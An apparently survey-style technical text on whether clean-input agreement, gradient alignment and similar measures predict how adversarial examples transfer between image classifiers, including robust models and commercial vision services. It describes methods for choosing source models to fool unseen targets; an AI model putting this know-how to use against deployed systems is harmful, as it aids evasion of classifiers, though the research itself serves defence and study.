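Agreement on clean inputs takes the least compute of the three predictors, but it is the least tested. There seems to be no published study that correlates error consistency with transfer rates across many pairs of image classifiers. The support for it comes from a theorem, an experiment with small decision trees and some indirect evidence from larger models.

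### Three ways to count agreement

The simplest measure is the share of images on which two models predict the same label. Its weakness is that any two accurate models score high on it. If each model is wrong on 5% of images, they agree on at least 90%, however different their mistakes are.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, removed this effect with error consistency, which records only whether each model is right or wrong. If two models have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and make independent errors, the share of images on which they are both right or both wrong is

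$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, which expresses the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ beyond this level as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models are each 80% accurate. By chance, both would be right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time. If they actually agree 86% of the time, kappa is 0.18/0.32, or about 0.56. Both models are then wrong on 13% of images, and each is wrong alone on another 7%. The other model shares 65% of each model's errors, compared with 20% by chance.

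Kappa does not depend on which wrong label each model gives. Wrong-label agreement adds this information by measuring the share of jointly misclassified images to which both models give the same wrong label. The table continues the example, assuming the models give the same wrong label on 8% of all images.

| Measure (invented figures) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal predictions | 73% both right + 8% same wrong label | 81% |
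| Error consistency | (86% − 68%) ÷ (100% − 68%) | 0.56 |
| Wrong-label agreement | 8% ÷ 13% | 62% |

With a thousand classes, the chance level of wrong-label agreement is much higher than the figure of about 0.1% that uniformly random errors would produce. Most models confuse similar classes, such as two breeds of terrier, so they make many of the same mistakes independently.

Studies also use the name "Cohen's kappa" for different quantities. The version in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* compares the labels that models predict instead of whether each prediction is correct. With a thousand equally common classes, chance agreement on labels is close to zero, so two 80% accurate models with independent errors would score about 0.64 on this version and 0 on error consistency.

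Error consistency doesn't remove the effect of accuracy completely. If one model is 95% accurate and the other 80%, they differ on at least 15% of images, and kappa can't exceed 0.35 even if the worse model misclassifies every image that the better one does. A low kappa may therefore reflect only a gap in accuracy. For label disagreement, the survey describes a correction that places the observed value on a scale between the smallest and largest values that the two error rates allow (here 15% and 25%).

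### Why shared errors might predict transfer

An image that two models both misclassify lies on the wrong side of both decision boundaries. If there are many such images, the boundaries probably run close together near the data, so a perturbation that pushes an image across one will often push it across the other.

The models may also rely on the same cues. Two models that recognise animals mainly by their fur will both misclassify a photograph of a shorn sheep, and an attack that alters the texture of the fur should cause errors in both.

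Neither argument guarantees that two models with shared errors on clean images will also share adversarial examples. A careful transfer test uses only images that both models classify correctly, so it excludes the images on which they share errors. Shared errors can therefore predict transfer only if models with similar decision boundaries around the misclassified images also have similar boundaries around the correctly classified ones.

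To look for shared cues, Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks with human observers on silhouettes, line drawings and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Models make many more errors on these unusual images than on ordinary photographs. On all three kinds of image, the networks, whatever their architecture, were more consistent with one another than people were. On the line drawings and the mixed pictures, consistency between networks and people was close to zero.

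They concluded that networks and people probably use very different strategies. They considered similar errors necessary for a shared strategy but not proof of one, since two classifiers can make the same errors for different reasons, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different steps.

### Hard images and wrong labels

Kappa corrects for how many errors each model makes but not for how hard each image is. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) points out that models trained on similar tasks tend to get easy examples right and difficult ones wrong, so we can't treat the models as independent.

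Shared difficulty with the same images can produce a high kappa by itself. Suppose a fifth of the images are hard, perhaps because they are blurred or crowded, and each model misclassifies 80% of these and 5% of the rest. Suppose also that the two models' errors are independent within each group, so the models have nothing in common except which images they find hard. Each model is then 80% accurate overall, and they are both wrong on the same 13% of images, which gives the same kappa of 0.56 as before.

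Incorrect labels have a similar effect. If 5% of the labels are wrong and both models recognise what those images show, both are marked wrong on all of them. For two 80% accurate models whose other errors are independent, this raises kappa from 0 to about 0.21. It also inflates wrong-label agreement, because both models give the same correct answer, which is scored as the same mistake.

One could correct for both problems by estimating how often a large pool of other models misclassifies each image, then using those rates to calculate chance agreement image by image. Agreement above chance would then be better evidence of a similarity specific to the pair. This correction would need many models' predictions on clean images, but no attacks.

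Even a perfectly corrected score would share a weakness of CKA, because clean images don't show how a model reacts to small changes that never occur in the data. The two models with the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree on every clean image, but their gradients are perpendicular. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* also warns that high agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that those inputs were easy to classify.

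### A theorem for models that rarely disagree

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved a connection between agreement on clean inputs and shared vulnerability. They assume that a generator $g$ produces every image from a latent vector $z$ of $d$ numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. The generator must be smooth, so that a small change in $z$ makes only a small change in the image. In the simplest case, the distance between two images is at most $L$ times the distance between their latent vectors.

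Take two classifiers that disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of these images, and suppose that no class of the first classifier takes up more than $\frac{1}{2} - \delta$ of them. Then the share of images for which some single perturbation of length at most $\eta$ changes both classifiers' predictions is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2} - 2\delta$$

In outline, the proof starts with an image that both classifiers label a dog. Dogs make up less than half the images and the classifiers rarely disagree, so at least half of all latent vectors produce images that neither classifier labels a dog. In a normal distribution, nearly every point is close to any region that contains half the probability. A short step in the latent space can therefore usually reach an image that both classifiers label as something else, and the image changes only slightly because the map from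 latent vectors to images is smooth.

For $\eta = 2L$, the guaranteed share is about $0.83 - 2\delta$. If the classifiers disagree on 3% of images, at least 77% of images have a perturbation that changes both predictions. If they disagree on 19%, as in the earlier example, the guarantee falls to 45%. Above about 42% disagreement, there is no guarantee, though the classifiers may still share perturbations.

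Whether $2L$ is a small change depends on the generator. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, which is about $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ latent dimensions. If $L$ is 1 on this scale, a perturbation of length $2L$ is about 20% of the average image length for 100 latent dimensions and 2% for 10,000.

The theorem guarantees that a shared perturbation exists, but not that an attack on one model will find it. In the $x_1$ and $x_2$ example, moving both features from 0.5 to −0.1 fools both models with a perturbation of length 0.85, but an attack on either model alone never transfers. An attacker with access to both models could find the shared perturbation, so the theorem is more informative about joint attacks than about transfer.

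The perturbation also need not exploit a flaw in the models. Two accurate models may both change their answer because the picture now shows a cat. Fawzi and colleagues accept that, under their assumptions, small perturbations would also fool people. They argue that if human vision is robust to such changes, then no smooth generator with many latent dimensions can describe natural images. In that case, the theorem would not apply to photographs.

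### Equally accurate models that disagree

Training often produces many models that are nearly as accurate as the best one but make different predictions. Researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set. Differences in accuracy can't explain much of the disagreement within the set, because they are so small. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* whether an organisation under attack could switch to another model from the set.

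Their argument begins with the fact that two models' error rates on a set of attacked inputs can't differ by more than the share of those inputs on which the models disagree. If an attack makes the best model wrong on 95% of inputs and another model disagrees with it on 10% of them, the other model is wrong on at least 85%.

The inequality concerns disagreement after the attack, which can't be measured without running the attack. With two classes and an attack that always succeeds, the inequality becomes an identity, because the other model is right exactly where it disagrees with the attacked one. Disagreement on clean inputs can predict transfer only if it tracks disagreement on attacked inputs.

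For linear models, Hsu and colleagues prove a result about the angle between the weights. They attack the best model, with weights $\hat{w}$, using an $\ell_2$ budget of $\eta$. The loss of another model with weights $w$ on the attacked inputs is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi\!\left(y_i\, w^\top x_i - \eta\, \|w\|_2 \cos(w, \hat{w})\right)$$

where $\phi$ is a loss that falls as the margin $y_i\, w^\top x_i$ grows. The attack reduces every margin by the same amount, which is proportional to the cosine between the two models' weights. For a linear model the weights determine the direction of the gradient, so this is the gradient alignment of Demontis and colleagues again.

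With the exponential loss and weights of length 1, the attack multiplies a model's loss by $e^{\eta \cos(w, \hat{w})}$. At a budget of $\eta = 1$, the loss grows to about 2.5 times its clean value for a cosine of 0.9 and 1.6 times for a cosine of 0.5. Hsu and colleagues also prove that, as the attack gets stronger, a model at a larger angle to the attacked one eventually has a lower loss than a model at a smaller angle, even if the first model's loss was higher on clean data.

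Clean agreement determines this angle only under special conditions. If the data spread equally in all directions and neither model has a constant term, two linear models that differ by an angle $\theta$ disagree on a share $\theta/\pi$ of inputs. Disagreeing on 10% of inputs would then mean an angle of 18 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.95.

The two-class formula is far off for real image classifiers. The ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 that Ma and colleagues compared gave the same prediction on 80.7% of images before any alignment. The formula predicts a gradient cosine of about 0.82 from that agreement, but the measured cosine was 0.043. The formula doesn't strictly apply to a thousand classes or to curved boundaries. However, much of the gap probably arises because a model's gradient depends on how the model responds to changes in directions in which images barely vary, while its clean predictions,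 like CKA, hardly depend on this.

Hsu and colleagues note that two linear models can also have parallel boundaries, with one shifted relative to the other. The models disagree on every input between the boundaries, but their gradients point the same way, so a strong enough attack on one will fool the other.

Their experiment used small decision trees, which let them test clean disagreement directly. For each dataset, they enumerated all the perturbations that made the best tree wrong and measured how accurate the other trees in the Rashomon set were on the perturbed inputs. They then compared this accuracy with the share of clean inputs on which each tree's prediction differed from the best tree's. Trees that differed more on clean inputs were clearly more accurate under the attack, and the most robust trees differed greatly from the attacked one.

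This is the best evidence that clean disagreement predicts low transfer, and it is more convincing because the trees are almost equally accurate. But the result may not hold for images. A small tree uses only a few features, and when features take only two values, an attacked input is often a combination that also occurs in ordinary data. Clean disagreement and attacked disagreement are then measured on many of the same combinations. An adversarial photograph, by contrast, contains a pattern that ordinary photographs don't.

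The experiment also attacked only the best tree, so it doesn't distinguish trees that matched the source poorly from trees that would withstand any attack. It did not vary the attack's strength in this comparison either. The advantage of more distant models under stronger attacks has been proved for linear models, where distance means an angle between weights.

### Indirect evidence from image classifiers

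Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) came closest to a large-scale test in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, although their aim was to use transfer itself to measure how similar models are. They compared 69 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers, all with accuracies between 79% and 83%. For each of the 2,346 pairs, they ran PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, averaged the transfer rates in the two directions over images that both models classified correctly, and took the logarithm of the average.

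They then averaged the outputs of the two models in each pair and recorded how much this reduced the error rate. Two models that make the same mistakes gain little from averaging, so the reduction is an indirect measure of their shared errors on clean inputs. The reduction had a correlation of −0.32 with transfer. Pairs with more transfer tended to gain less, which is consistent with their sharing more errors, but the relationship accounts for only about 10% of the variation.

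The effect is small in Hwang and colleagues' own grouping of the models, although they call this correlation strong. They sorted the 69 models into ten clusters by how adversarial examples transferred between them. Averaging two models from the same cluster reduced the error rate by 7.13%, and averaging two from different clusters reduced it by 7.84%. If each model is wrong on 20% of images, the error rate falls to 18.6% in the first case and 18.4% in the second. Larger groups drawn from more clusters also had fewer images that every member misclassified.

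Error consistency itself might be a better predictor than this. The gain from averaging also depends on each model's confidence, since a wrong answer with high confidence can outweigh a right one with low confidence. The correlation might be lower within families of architectures than across all the models, if much of it comes from differences between families.

Hwang and colleagues doubt that measures based on predictions are much use for comparing recent networks, because their predictions are so similar. Transfer still distinguishes these networks clearly. The typical transfer rate, converted from the paper's logarithms, was about 69% between ResNet-50 networks trained from different starting weights, and only 15% across all 69 architectures.

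The experiment by Ma and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Training the ResNet-50 to copy the ResNet-18 nearly doubled transfer but raised the two models' agreement on clean images by less than two percentage points. Raw agreement may therefore be too coarse to detect changes that matter greatly to an attacker.

Raw agreement is much less informative for very accurate models, as comparisons between convolutional networks and vision transformers show. Mahmood and colleagues tested a ViT-L-16 with 99.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a BiT-M-R50 with 97.5%, so the two models' predictions must match on at least 96.6% of clean images. Yet fewer than half of the adversarial examples made on either model fooled the other.

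Error consistency would be hard to estimate for this pair. On 10,000 test images, one model would make about 90 errors and the other about 250, and they would both misclassify about two of the same images by chance. A few incorrect labels could change the score substantially.

Mahmood and colleagues found that transfer was usually low between model families and higher within them. They treated the BiT models and ordinary ResNets as separate families, although both are convolutional. If the high error consistency that Geirhos and colleagues found among convolutional networks extends to these models, it would wrongly predict high transfer between them. The two studies used different networks and images, so this is only a reason to doubt that error consistency predicts transfer.

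### The missing test

The 69 models of Hwang and colleagues would suit a direct test because their accuracies are similar enough to put little limit on kappa. Even for a 79% and an 83% accurate model, kappa could reach 0.87. The attacks, which take the most computation, have already been run on every model, so the test would only require running each model once on the clean ImageNet validation images and comparing the errors. Klause and Bunzel could have made the same comparison for their 20 networks. They instead inferred from the narrow range of CKA scores that the networks' predictions did not differ widely.

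The test should treat the two directions of transfer separately, which gives 4,692 ordered pairs, and subtract from each pair's transfer rate the baseline forecast based on the source and target averages. Kappa should account for the difficulty of each image. Researchers should then report the correlation between kappa and the remaining transfer separately for pairs within a family and pairs across families. If error consistency only distinguishes convolutional networks from transformers, architecture names would predict transfer just as well without any measurement.

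Wrong-label agreement should be compared separately with targeted transfer. Two models that mistake the same huskies for wolves may share their nearest class boundary, which would help an attacker who wants the label "wolf".

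## Source strength, target weakness and attack size

The three similarity scores stay the same when source and target swap places, but transfer rates often change. Suppose that, in some direction from an image, model A's decision boundary is one unit away and model B's is two units away. The gap between the boundaries is one unit whichever model we start from. But an attack that stops just past B's boundary has also crossed A's, while an attack that stops just past A's boundary does not reach B's.

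Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, describe how this asymmetry led other researchers to doubt that similar boundaries explain transfer. It is really only an argument against similarity being the whole explanation. The baseline forecast already covers the general strength of the source and the general weakness of the target. Adding a term for the pair gives the full transfer rate from source $i$ to target $j$:

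$$T_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + s_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rate over all pairs, $a_i$ is how far source $i$'s average across targets exceeds $\mu$, and $b_j$ is how far target $j$'s average across sources exceeds $\mu$. The remainder, $s_{ij}$, is specific to the pair and is the only part that similarity between the two models needs to explain. Demontis and colleagues try to explain $a_i$ with loss variability and $b_j$ with gradient size.

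If the pair effect is symmetric, it cancels when we compare the two directions:

$$T_{ij} - T_{ji} = (a_i - b_i) - (a_j - b_j)$$

The gap between the two directions of transfer then depends only on how each model's strength as a source compares with its weakness as a target. A symmetric score can't predict this gap because it is the same in both directions.

### Removing the averages

The table below gives invented transfer rates for three sources and three targets, with the similarity of each pair in brackets.

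| | Target X | Target Y | Target Z | Source average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 74% (0.82) | 56% (0.72) | 50% (0.56) | 60% |
| Source B | 46% (0.62) | 44% (0.52) | 30% (0.36) | 40% |
| Source C | 30% (0.36) | 20% (0.26) | 10% (0.28) | 20% |
| Target average | 50% | 40% | 30% | 40% |

Similarity and transfer have a correlation of 0.97. For each pair, we subtract the forecast based on the averages from the transfer rate. For A and X, the forecast is 60 + 50 − 40 = 70%, which leaves a remainder of 4 points.

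| | Target X | Target Y | Target Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Source B | −4 | +4 | 0 |
| Source C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two pairs that transfer better than forecast have similarities of 0.82 and 0.52, and the two that transfer worse have 0.72 and 0.62. Both groups average 0.67, and the correlation between similarity and the remainder is exactly zero.

Similarity seemed to work because source A was both the strongest source and the one most similar to every target. This could easily happen with real models, as Demontis and colleagues' low-complexity sources suggest. A similarity score would still correctly lead an attacker to choose A. But the attacker could have learned that A is strong by testing it on any few models, and would then have chosen it for every target.

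When the same models serve as sources and targets, a model's attack on itself isn't counted, so the strongest source is missing from its own column and simple averages are slightly off. Fitting all the source and target effects together by least squares corrects this. Success rates also can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a source that is 20 points weaker on most targets can't be 20 points weaker on a target that is fooled only 10% of the time. Converting the rates to log-odds first makes it more plausible to add source and target effects.

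### Shared models and shared families

A study of 20 networks has 380 ordered pairs, but the pairs are not independent. If one network is unusually easy to fool, attacks from all 19 others succeed against it more often, and an ordinary significance test counts those 19 success rates as separate pieces of evidence. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation must reach 0.10 with 380 independent observations and 0.44 with 20. The appropriate threshold for pairs of networks depends on how strong the source and target effects are.

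A permutation test accounts for the dependence between pairs. The researcher keeps the table of transfer rates fixed, shuffles the network names in the similarity table, and recalculates the correlation, perhaps a thousand times. Each shuffled table preserves the dependence, so the share of shuffles whose correlation matches or exceeds the real one is a valid p-value.

Model families can also make a similarity score look more predictive than it is. Among ten convolutional networks and ten transformers, for example, attacks might transfer 40% of the time within a family and 10% across families, while the similarity score is 0.8 within and 0.4 across. The correlation is perfect, but the score shows only whether two models belong to the same family. Subtracting source and target averages does not help, because every model in this example has the same averages. Only separate correlations within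 and across families would reveal the problem.

Hwang and colleagues compared 69 ImageNet classifiers, describing each by 13 components. They trained a regression model to predict how well adversarial examples transfer between two classifiers from the components in which the classifiers differ. The basic architecture (convolutional network, transformer or multilayer perceptron) mattered most. The design of the input layer and the input resolution mattered about as much as the activation function, the type of normalisation or whether the model used attention. Depth-wise convolutions, which save computation by filtering each channel separately, made little difference.

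Hwang and colleagues found that models with similar names can fall into different clusters. A small vision transformer that divides the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches was grouped with two perceptron networks, ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S, and this way of dividing the image was the cluster's most characteristic feature. A larger vision transformer with 32-pixel patches was grouped with convolutional networks in another cluster. Any similarity measure should therefore beat a forecast made from a list of such components, which takes no computation. Hwang and colleagues did not subtract source and target effects, so some of the components may matter because they make a model a strong source or a weak target.

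### A fair comparison of the three measures

A fair comparison would use several dozen models from many families and attack them all in the same way, at more than one budget, on images that every model classifies correctly. The researchers would calculate gradient alignment, CKA and error consistency for the same pairs of models. They would then hold out one model at a time, removing every pair that includes it, and use the remaining pairs to forecast its transfer rates. A random split of the pairs, like Klause and Bunzel's, is not enough.

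The target effect is unknown for a new target until someone attacks it, but it raises or lowers the rate by the same amount for every source, so it does not change which source is best. The baseline therefore ranks the sources by their average strength against the models already tested, and a similarity measure is useful if it improves this ranking. For a new source, the corresponding baseline ranks the targets by their average weakness.

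Researchers should repeat these tests with whole model families held out, because a ResNet-101's transfer rates can be guessed from a ResNet-50's. Besides correlations, they should report how much transfer an attacker loses by using the source predicted to be best instead of the actual best one. No published study seems to have compared all three measures in this way.

### Sensitivity maps and robust models

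In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the family that matters is not an architecture but a way of training. They took four architectures (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B) and compared an ordinary version of each with a robust one. They argue that the ordinary gradient cosine gives too much weight to the many pixel values that a robust model almost ignores. Their alternative, the adversarial sensitivity map, replaces the gradient entry $G$ at each pixel value with a label:

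$$\ell = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |G| \le 10^{-5} \\ \mathrm{sign}(G) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The similarity of two models is the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 images. Suppose the maps have $n_1$ and $n_2$ nonzero labels. If the maps have the same nonzero label at $p$ values and opposite labels at $q$ values, the cosine is

$$\frac{p - q}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

The score is close to the sign agreement that determines how well an FGSM step transfers, but it counts every sensitive value equally. It is also limited when the two models have different numbers of sensitive values. If one has 10,000 and the other 90,000, the score can't exceed one third, even if the models agree wherever both are sensitive. Robust models have many more gradient entries near zero, so this limit may explain some of the low similarity between robust and ordinary models. The fixed threshold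 also makes the map depend on the model's confidence, because higher confidence shrinks the gradients.

Wang and colleagues found similarities near zero between ordinary models and between ordinary and robust models. The robust models all had positive similarity with one another, despite their different architectures. Normalised transfer rates followed the same pattern. The table gives the rates between robust models for PGD at a budget of 4/255, calculated from their success rates on 500 images.

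| Robust source | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.21 | – | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| ViT-B | 0.23 | 0.11 | – | 0.17 |
| Swin-B | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.32 | – |

The average is 0.18. By comparison, examples made on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the robust ResNet-50 on 0.4% of images, a normalised rate of about 0.01, and fooled the other three ordinary models on 1.4% to 3.6%.

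Much of the contrast comes from the normalisation. The raw transfer rate between robust models averages only 5.8%, and examples made on the robust ResNet-50 fool the ordinary one 5.6% of the time. The normalised rates differ because a direct attack always fools the ordinary model but fools the robust models only 14% to 42% of the time.

The normalised rates are still probably the better guide to alignment. An attack in a good direction needs only a small part of the budget to fool an ordinary model, so an attack in a poor direction can often succeed by using the rest. On a robust model, many of the images that can be attacked at all need most of the budget, so an attack from another model succeeds on them only if its direction is good.

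Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a system that answers questions about pictures. They kept the language model fixed and changed only the network that processes the image. Attacks transferred between three robust versions of this network 6.0% to 11.8% of the time, while direct attacks succeeded only 12.8% to 13.8% of the time. The highest normalised transfer rate was 0.91. Attacks made with an ordinary network fooled the robust systems at most 0.6% of the time. However, the three robust networks share an architecture, so they have more in common than the four robust classifiers.

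Their evidence on purifiers, which clean up an image before it is classified, is harder to interpret. Some purifiers have no usable gradient, so Wang and colleagues added random noise to each image five times and labelled every value by how it changed in the purified image: 0 if it hardly moved, −1 if it moved in the same direction whatever the sign of the noise, and +1 otherwise. All pairs of purifiers had positive similarity on the resulting maps.

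But for purifiers, +1 only means that a value is still sensitive, so the score expected by chance is no longer zero. Two purifiers that each independently label a random 60% of values +1 and a random 10% −1 would score about 0.36. Attacks made through one diffusion purifier did fool systems with eight other purifiers 58% to 96% of the time. But all of these systems used the same ResNet-50 classifier after the purifier, so they also shared that classifier's weaknesses.

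### What a large budget hides

Wang and colleagues argue against testing transfer with untargeted attacks at 16/255, the usual choice in this literature. A change that large may damage an image's content enough to confuse many models, even if they share no weakness. In their main example, which varies the source model, PGD fooled other ordinary models on 6.2% of images when the source was an ordinary ResNet-50 and on 78.5% when it was a robust Swin-B, with the same budget.

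The comparison also counts against their explanation, at least in its simplest form. Both attacks could change every pixel value by the same amount, so the size of the change can't explain a rate more than twelve times as high, and the pattern of the change must matter. Perturbations made on robust models may alter the parts of the picture that people and models both use, which would damage its content but also be a kind of shared vulnerability.

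Targeted tests are a better safeguard, since general damage to an image is unlikely to produce one chosen label out of a thousand. At 16/255, the average success of BFA, an attack that disrupts a model's internal features, fell from 51.4% untargeted to 0.6% targeted. Some of this drop is unrelated to transfer, because targeted BFA fooled even its own source model only 27.0% of the time. OPS gives a cleaner comparison, because its targeted version produced the chosen label on the source model for every image but still transferred far less often than the untargeted version.

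Normalised rates also rise with the budget, as the linear approximation implies. Between the robust classifiers, the average rate for PGD rises from 0.18 at a budget of 4/255 to 0.43 at 16/255, so a forecast needs both similarity and the budget as inputs.

Attacks with the same $\ell_\infty$ budget can differ in $\ell_2$ length. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the image-recognition services of Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google using 180 combinations of source model, training data and attack. Transfer correlated much more strongly with a perturbation's $\ell_2$ length than with its $\ell_\infty$ size, and single-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones. FGSM, a single-step attack, produces the greatest $\ell_2$ length that the budget allows, which may partly explain its advantage. Mao and colleagues also found that no source architecture was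 best against all the services.

### Does robustness cause both alignment and transfer?

Two models with the same architecture can share few adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues tested seven attacks between the ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50 at 4/255. Examples made on the ordinary version fooled the robust one 0.4% to 2.2% of the time, and those made on the robust version fooled the ordinary one 1.4% to 6.4% of the time. For PGD, the robust ResNet-50 was far more vulnerable to examples made on a robust ViT-B than to those made on the ordinary ResNet-50, with normalised fooling rates of 0.23 and 0.01.

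Both groups contain the same four architectures, so the training method is the most likely cause of both the alignment and the transfer. This does not establish that alignment causes the transfer, because robust training also changes the size of a model's gradients and the smoothness of its loss, and may lead models towards similar representations. The four robust models form only six pairs, too few to tell whether more closely aligned pairs share more adversarial examples.

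A better test would train robust models whose gradients point in different directions, as Wang and colleagues recommend for defence. If transfer between the models fell while each stayed as hard to attack directly, alignment would be a cause of transfer and not just a side effect.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found the same grouping in a much larger collection of 181 models. The table shows how many percentage points nine attacks added, on average, to the targets' error rate. The defended source is the one with the median robustness in each collection.

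| Targets | Undefended source | Defended source |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Which source is better depends on the target, and no combination of a fixed source effect and a fixed target effect can produce that reversal. A similarity score that recorded only whether both models are defended would therefore predict some transfer beyond the source and target averages. The reversal also matters for security testing, because the strongest attack on defended CIFAR-10 models added 4.6 points of error when Fenaux and colleagues generated it on undefended sources, but 17.2 points when they used a defended source.

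One attack tested by Fenaux and colleagues, LGV, comes close to an experiment on source robustness. It continues training the source at a high learning rate before attacking it, which they suspect undoes much of a defended model's robustness. On CIFAR-10, the best-defended source transferred like an undefended one after this training. It added 89.5 points of error to undefended targets, nearly as much as undefended sources did with LGV (92.5), but only 3.8 points to defended targets. They did not measure the source's robustness after the extra training, so their explanation remains a guess.

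### How robust should a source be?

A little robustness can make a source much stronger even against ordinary targets. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon used ResNet-50 networks trained to withstand $\ell_2$ perturbations of different sizes. They ran targeted attacks at 16/255 on 1,000 images. The table gives the share of images to which each target assigned the chosen wrong label. CLIP is a model trained to match images with descriptions.

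| $\ell_2$ size in source's training | VGG16 | DenseNet121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Success against convolutional networks peaked at 0.1 and then fell, while attacks on the transformers worked best with somewhat more robust sources. Against robust targets, success kept rising substantially as the source became more robust. Springer and colleagues think that very robust sources don't use many of the features that ordinary models use, so attacks made with those sources don't alter those features.

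Their results don't necessarily conflict with the table from Fenaux and colleagues, in which defended sources did much worse on undefended targets, because the amounts of robustness are very different. The ImageNet defences that Fenaux and colleagues used come from a benchmark with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, which allows an $\ell_2$ change of about 6.1, some 60 times the 0.1 that worked best here.

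Springer and colleagues also tested a measure of representational similarity that depends on which model is the source. They altered one image until the source represented it much like a second image, then measured how similarly the target represented the altered image and the second one. With VGG16 as the target, the average cosine similarity was 0.33 for the ordinary source, 0.53 for the source trained at 0.1 and 0.33 for one trained at 5. This similarity rose and fell with the targeted transfer rate. But calculating it requires an attack on the source, so it saves little work compared with testing the transfer directly.

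Among models that are already robust, the source's robustness seems to matter less for transfer. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under direct attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten as sources against all the other defended models. Across the nine attacks, the correlation between a source's robustness and its transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that the source's robustness is not an important factor.

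Ten sources are too few to support such a firm conclusion. With ten independent models, even a correlation of 0.6 would not be significant at the 5% level, so the result is compatible with a moderate effect. The sources also differ in architecture and type of defence, which may hide the effect of robustness. Springer and colleagues varied only the robustness of a single architecture. The two studies are consistent if the large gain comes from becoming robust at all, rather than from further increases in robustness.

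### Choosing a source for each image

Attackers with many models to choose from can estimate both source strength and similarity before they attack. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, combine the two in a score called FiT:

$$\mathrm{FiT}(s, t, x) = \mathrm{ModSim}(s, t) \times \mathrm{TransQ}(s, x)$$

ModSim is the similarity of source $s$ and target $t$. The attacker sends 200 clean images to the target and compares its predictions with the source's, using a distance based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one model's predictions reduces uncertainty about the other's. ModSim is 1 minus this distance, so it is a version of agreement on clean inputs, and it needs only the predicted labels.

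TransQ estimates how well an attack on image $x$ made with source $s$ will transfer in general. The attacker computes the direction of the attack on the source and measures the distance $d_{s,\sigma}$ that the image has to move in this direction to fool each of the attacker's own models $\sigma$. TransQ is the inverse of the average distance over the set $F$ of these models:

$$\mathrm{TransQ}(s, x) = \left( \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{\sigma \in F} d_{s,\sigma} \right)^{-1}$$

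This requires no queries to the target. In the terms used above, TransQ estimates the source effect separately for each image, and ModSim is meant to capture the pair effect. For each image, the attacker picks the source with the highest FiT.

Maho and colleagues judged the choices by distance too, which avoids having to pick a budget. They assumed that the attacker moves each image just far enough in the source's direction to fool the target, which in practice takes a few more queries. If $D_{\text{transfer}}$ is the average distance needed, $D_{\text{direct}}$ is the average for a direct attack using the target's gradients, and $D_{\text{query}}$ is the average for attacks that use 2,000 queries but no gradients, their score is

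$$\frac{D_{\text{query}} - D_{\text{transfer}}}{D_{\text{query}} - D_{\text{direct}}}$$

A score of 1 means the transferred attack is as efficient as a direct one, and 0 means it is no better than the query-based attacks. The experiment used 48 ImageNet models as sources and targets on 100 images. The table gives average scores for three attacks designed for transfer.

| How the attacker chooses the source | DI | TAIG | DWP |
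|---|---|---|---|
| Best source | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| FiT | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| TransQ alone | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| ModSim alone | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 |
| At random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |

On average, a random source was worse than using queries with no source. For DI, which randomly transforms the image at each step, TransQ closed 79% of the gap between a random source and the best one, and adding similarity closed only another 3%. Choosing a source by similarity alone was better than choosing at random, but most of the useful information came from how well the source's attack on that image transferred to other models.

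Two features of the experiment put similarity at a disadvantage. ModSim alone picks one source for all images, whereas TransQ can pick a different one for each, and on about 40% of images some other source beat even the best single source. Maho and colleagues also excluded sources from the target's architecture family, where transfer was often highest. An attacker who might own a model from that family would probably gain more from measuring similarity.

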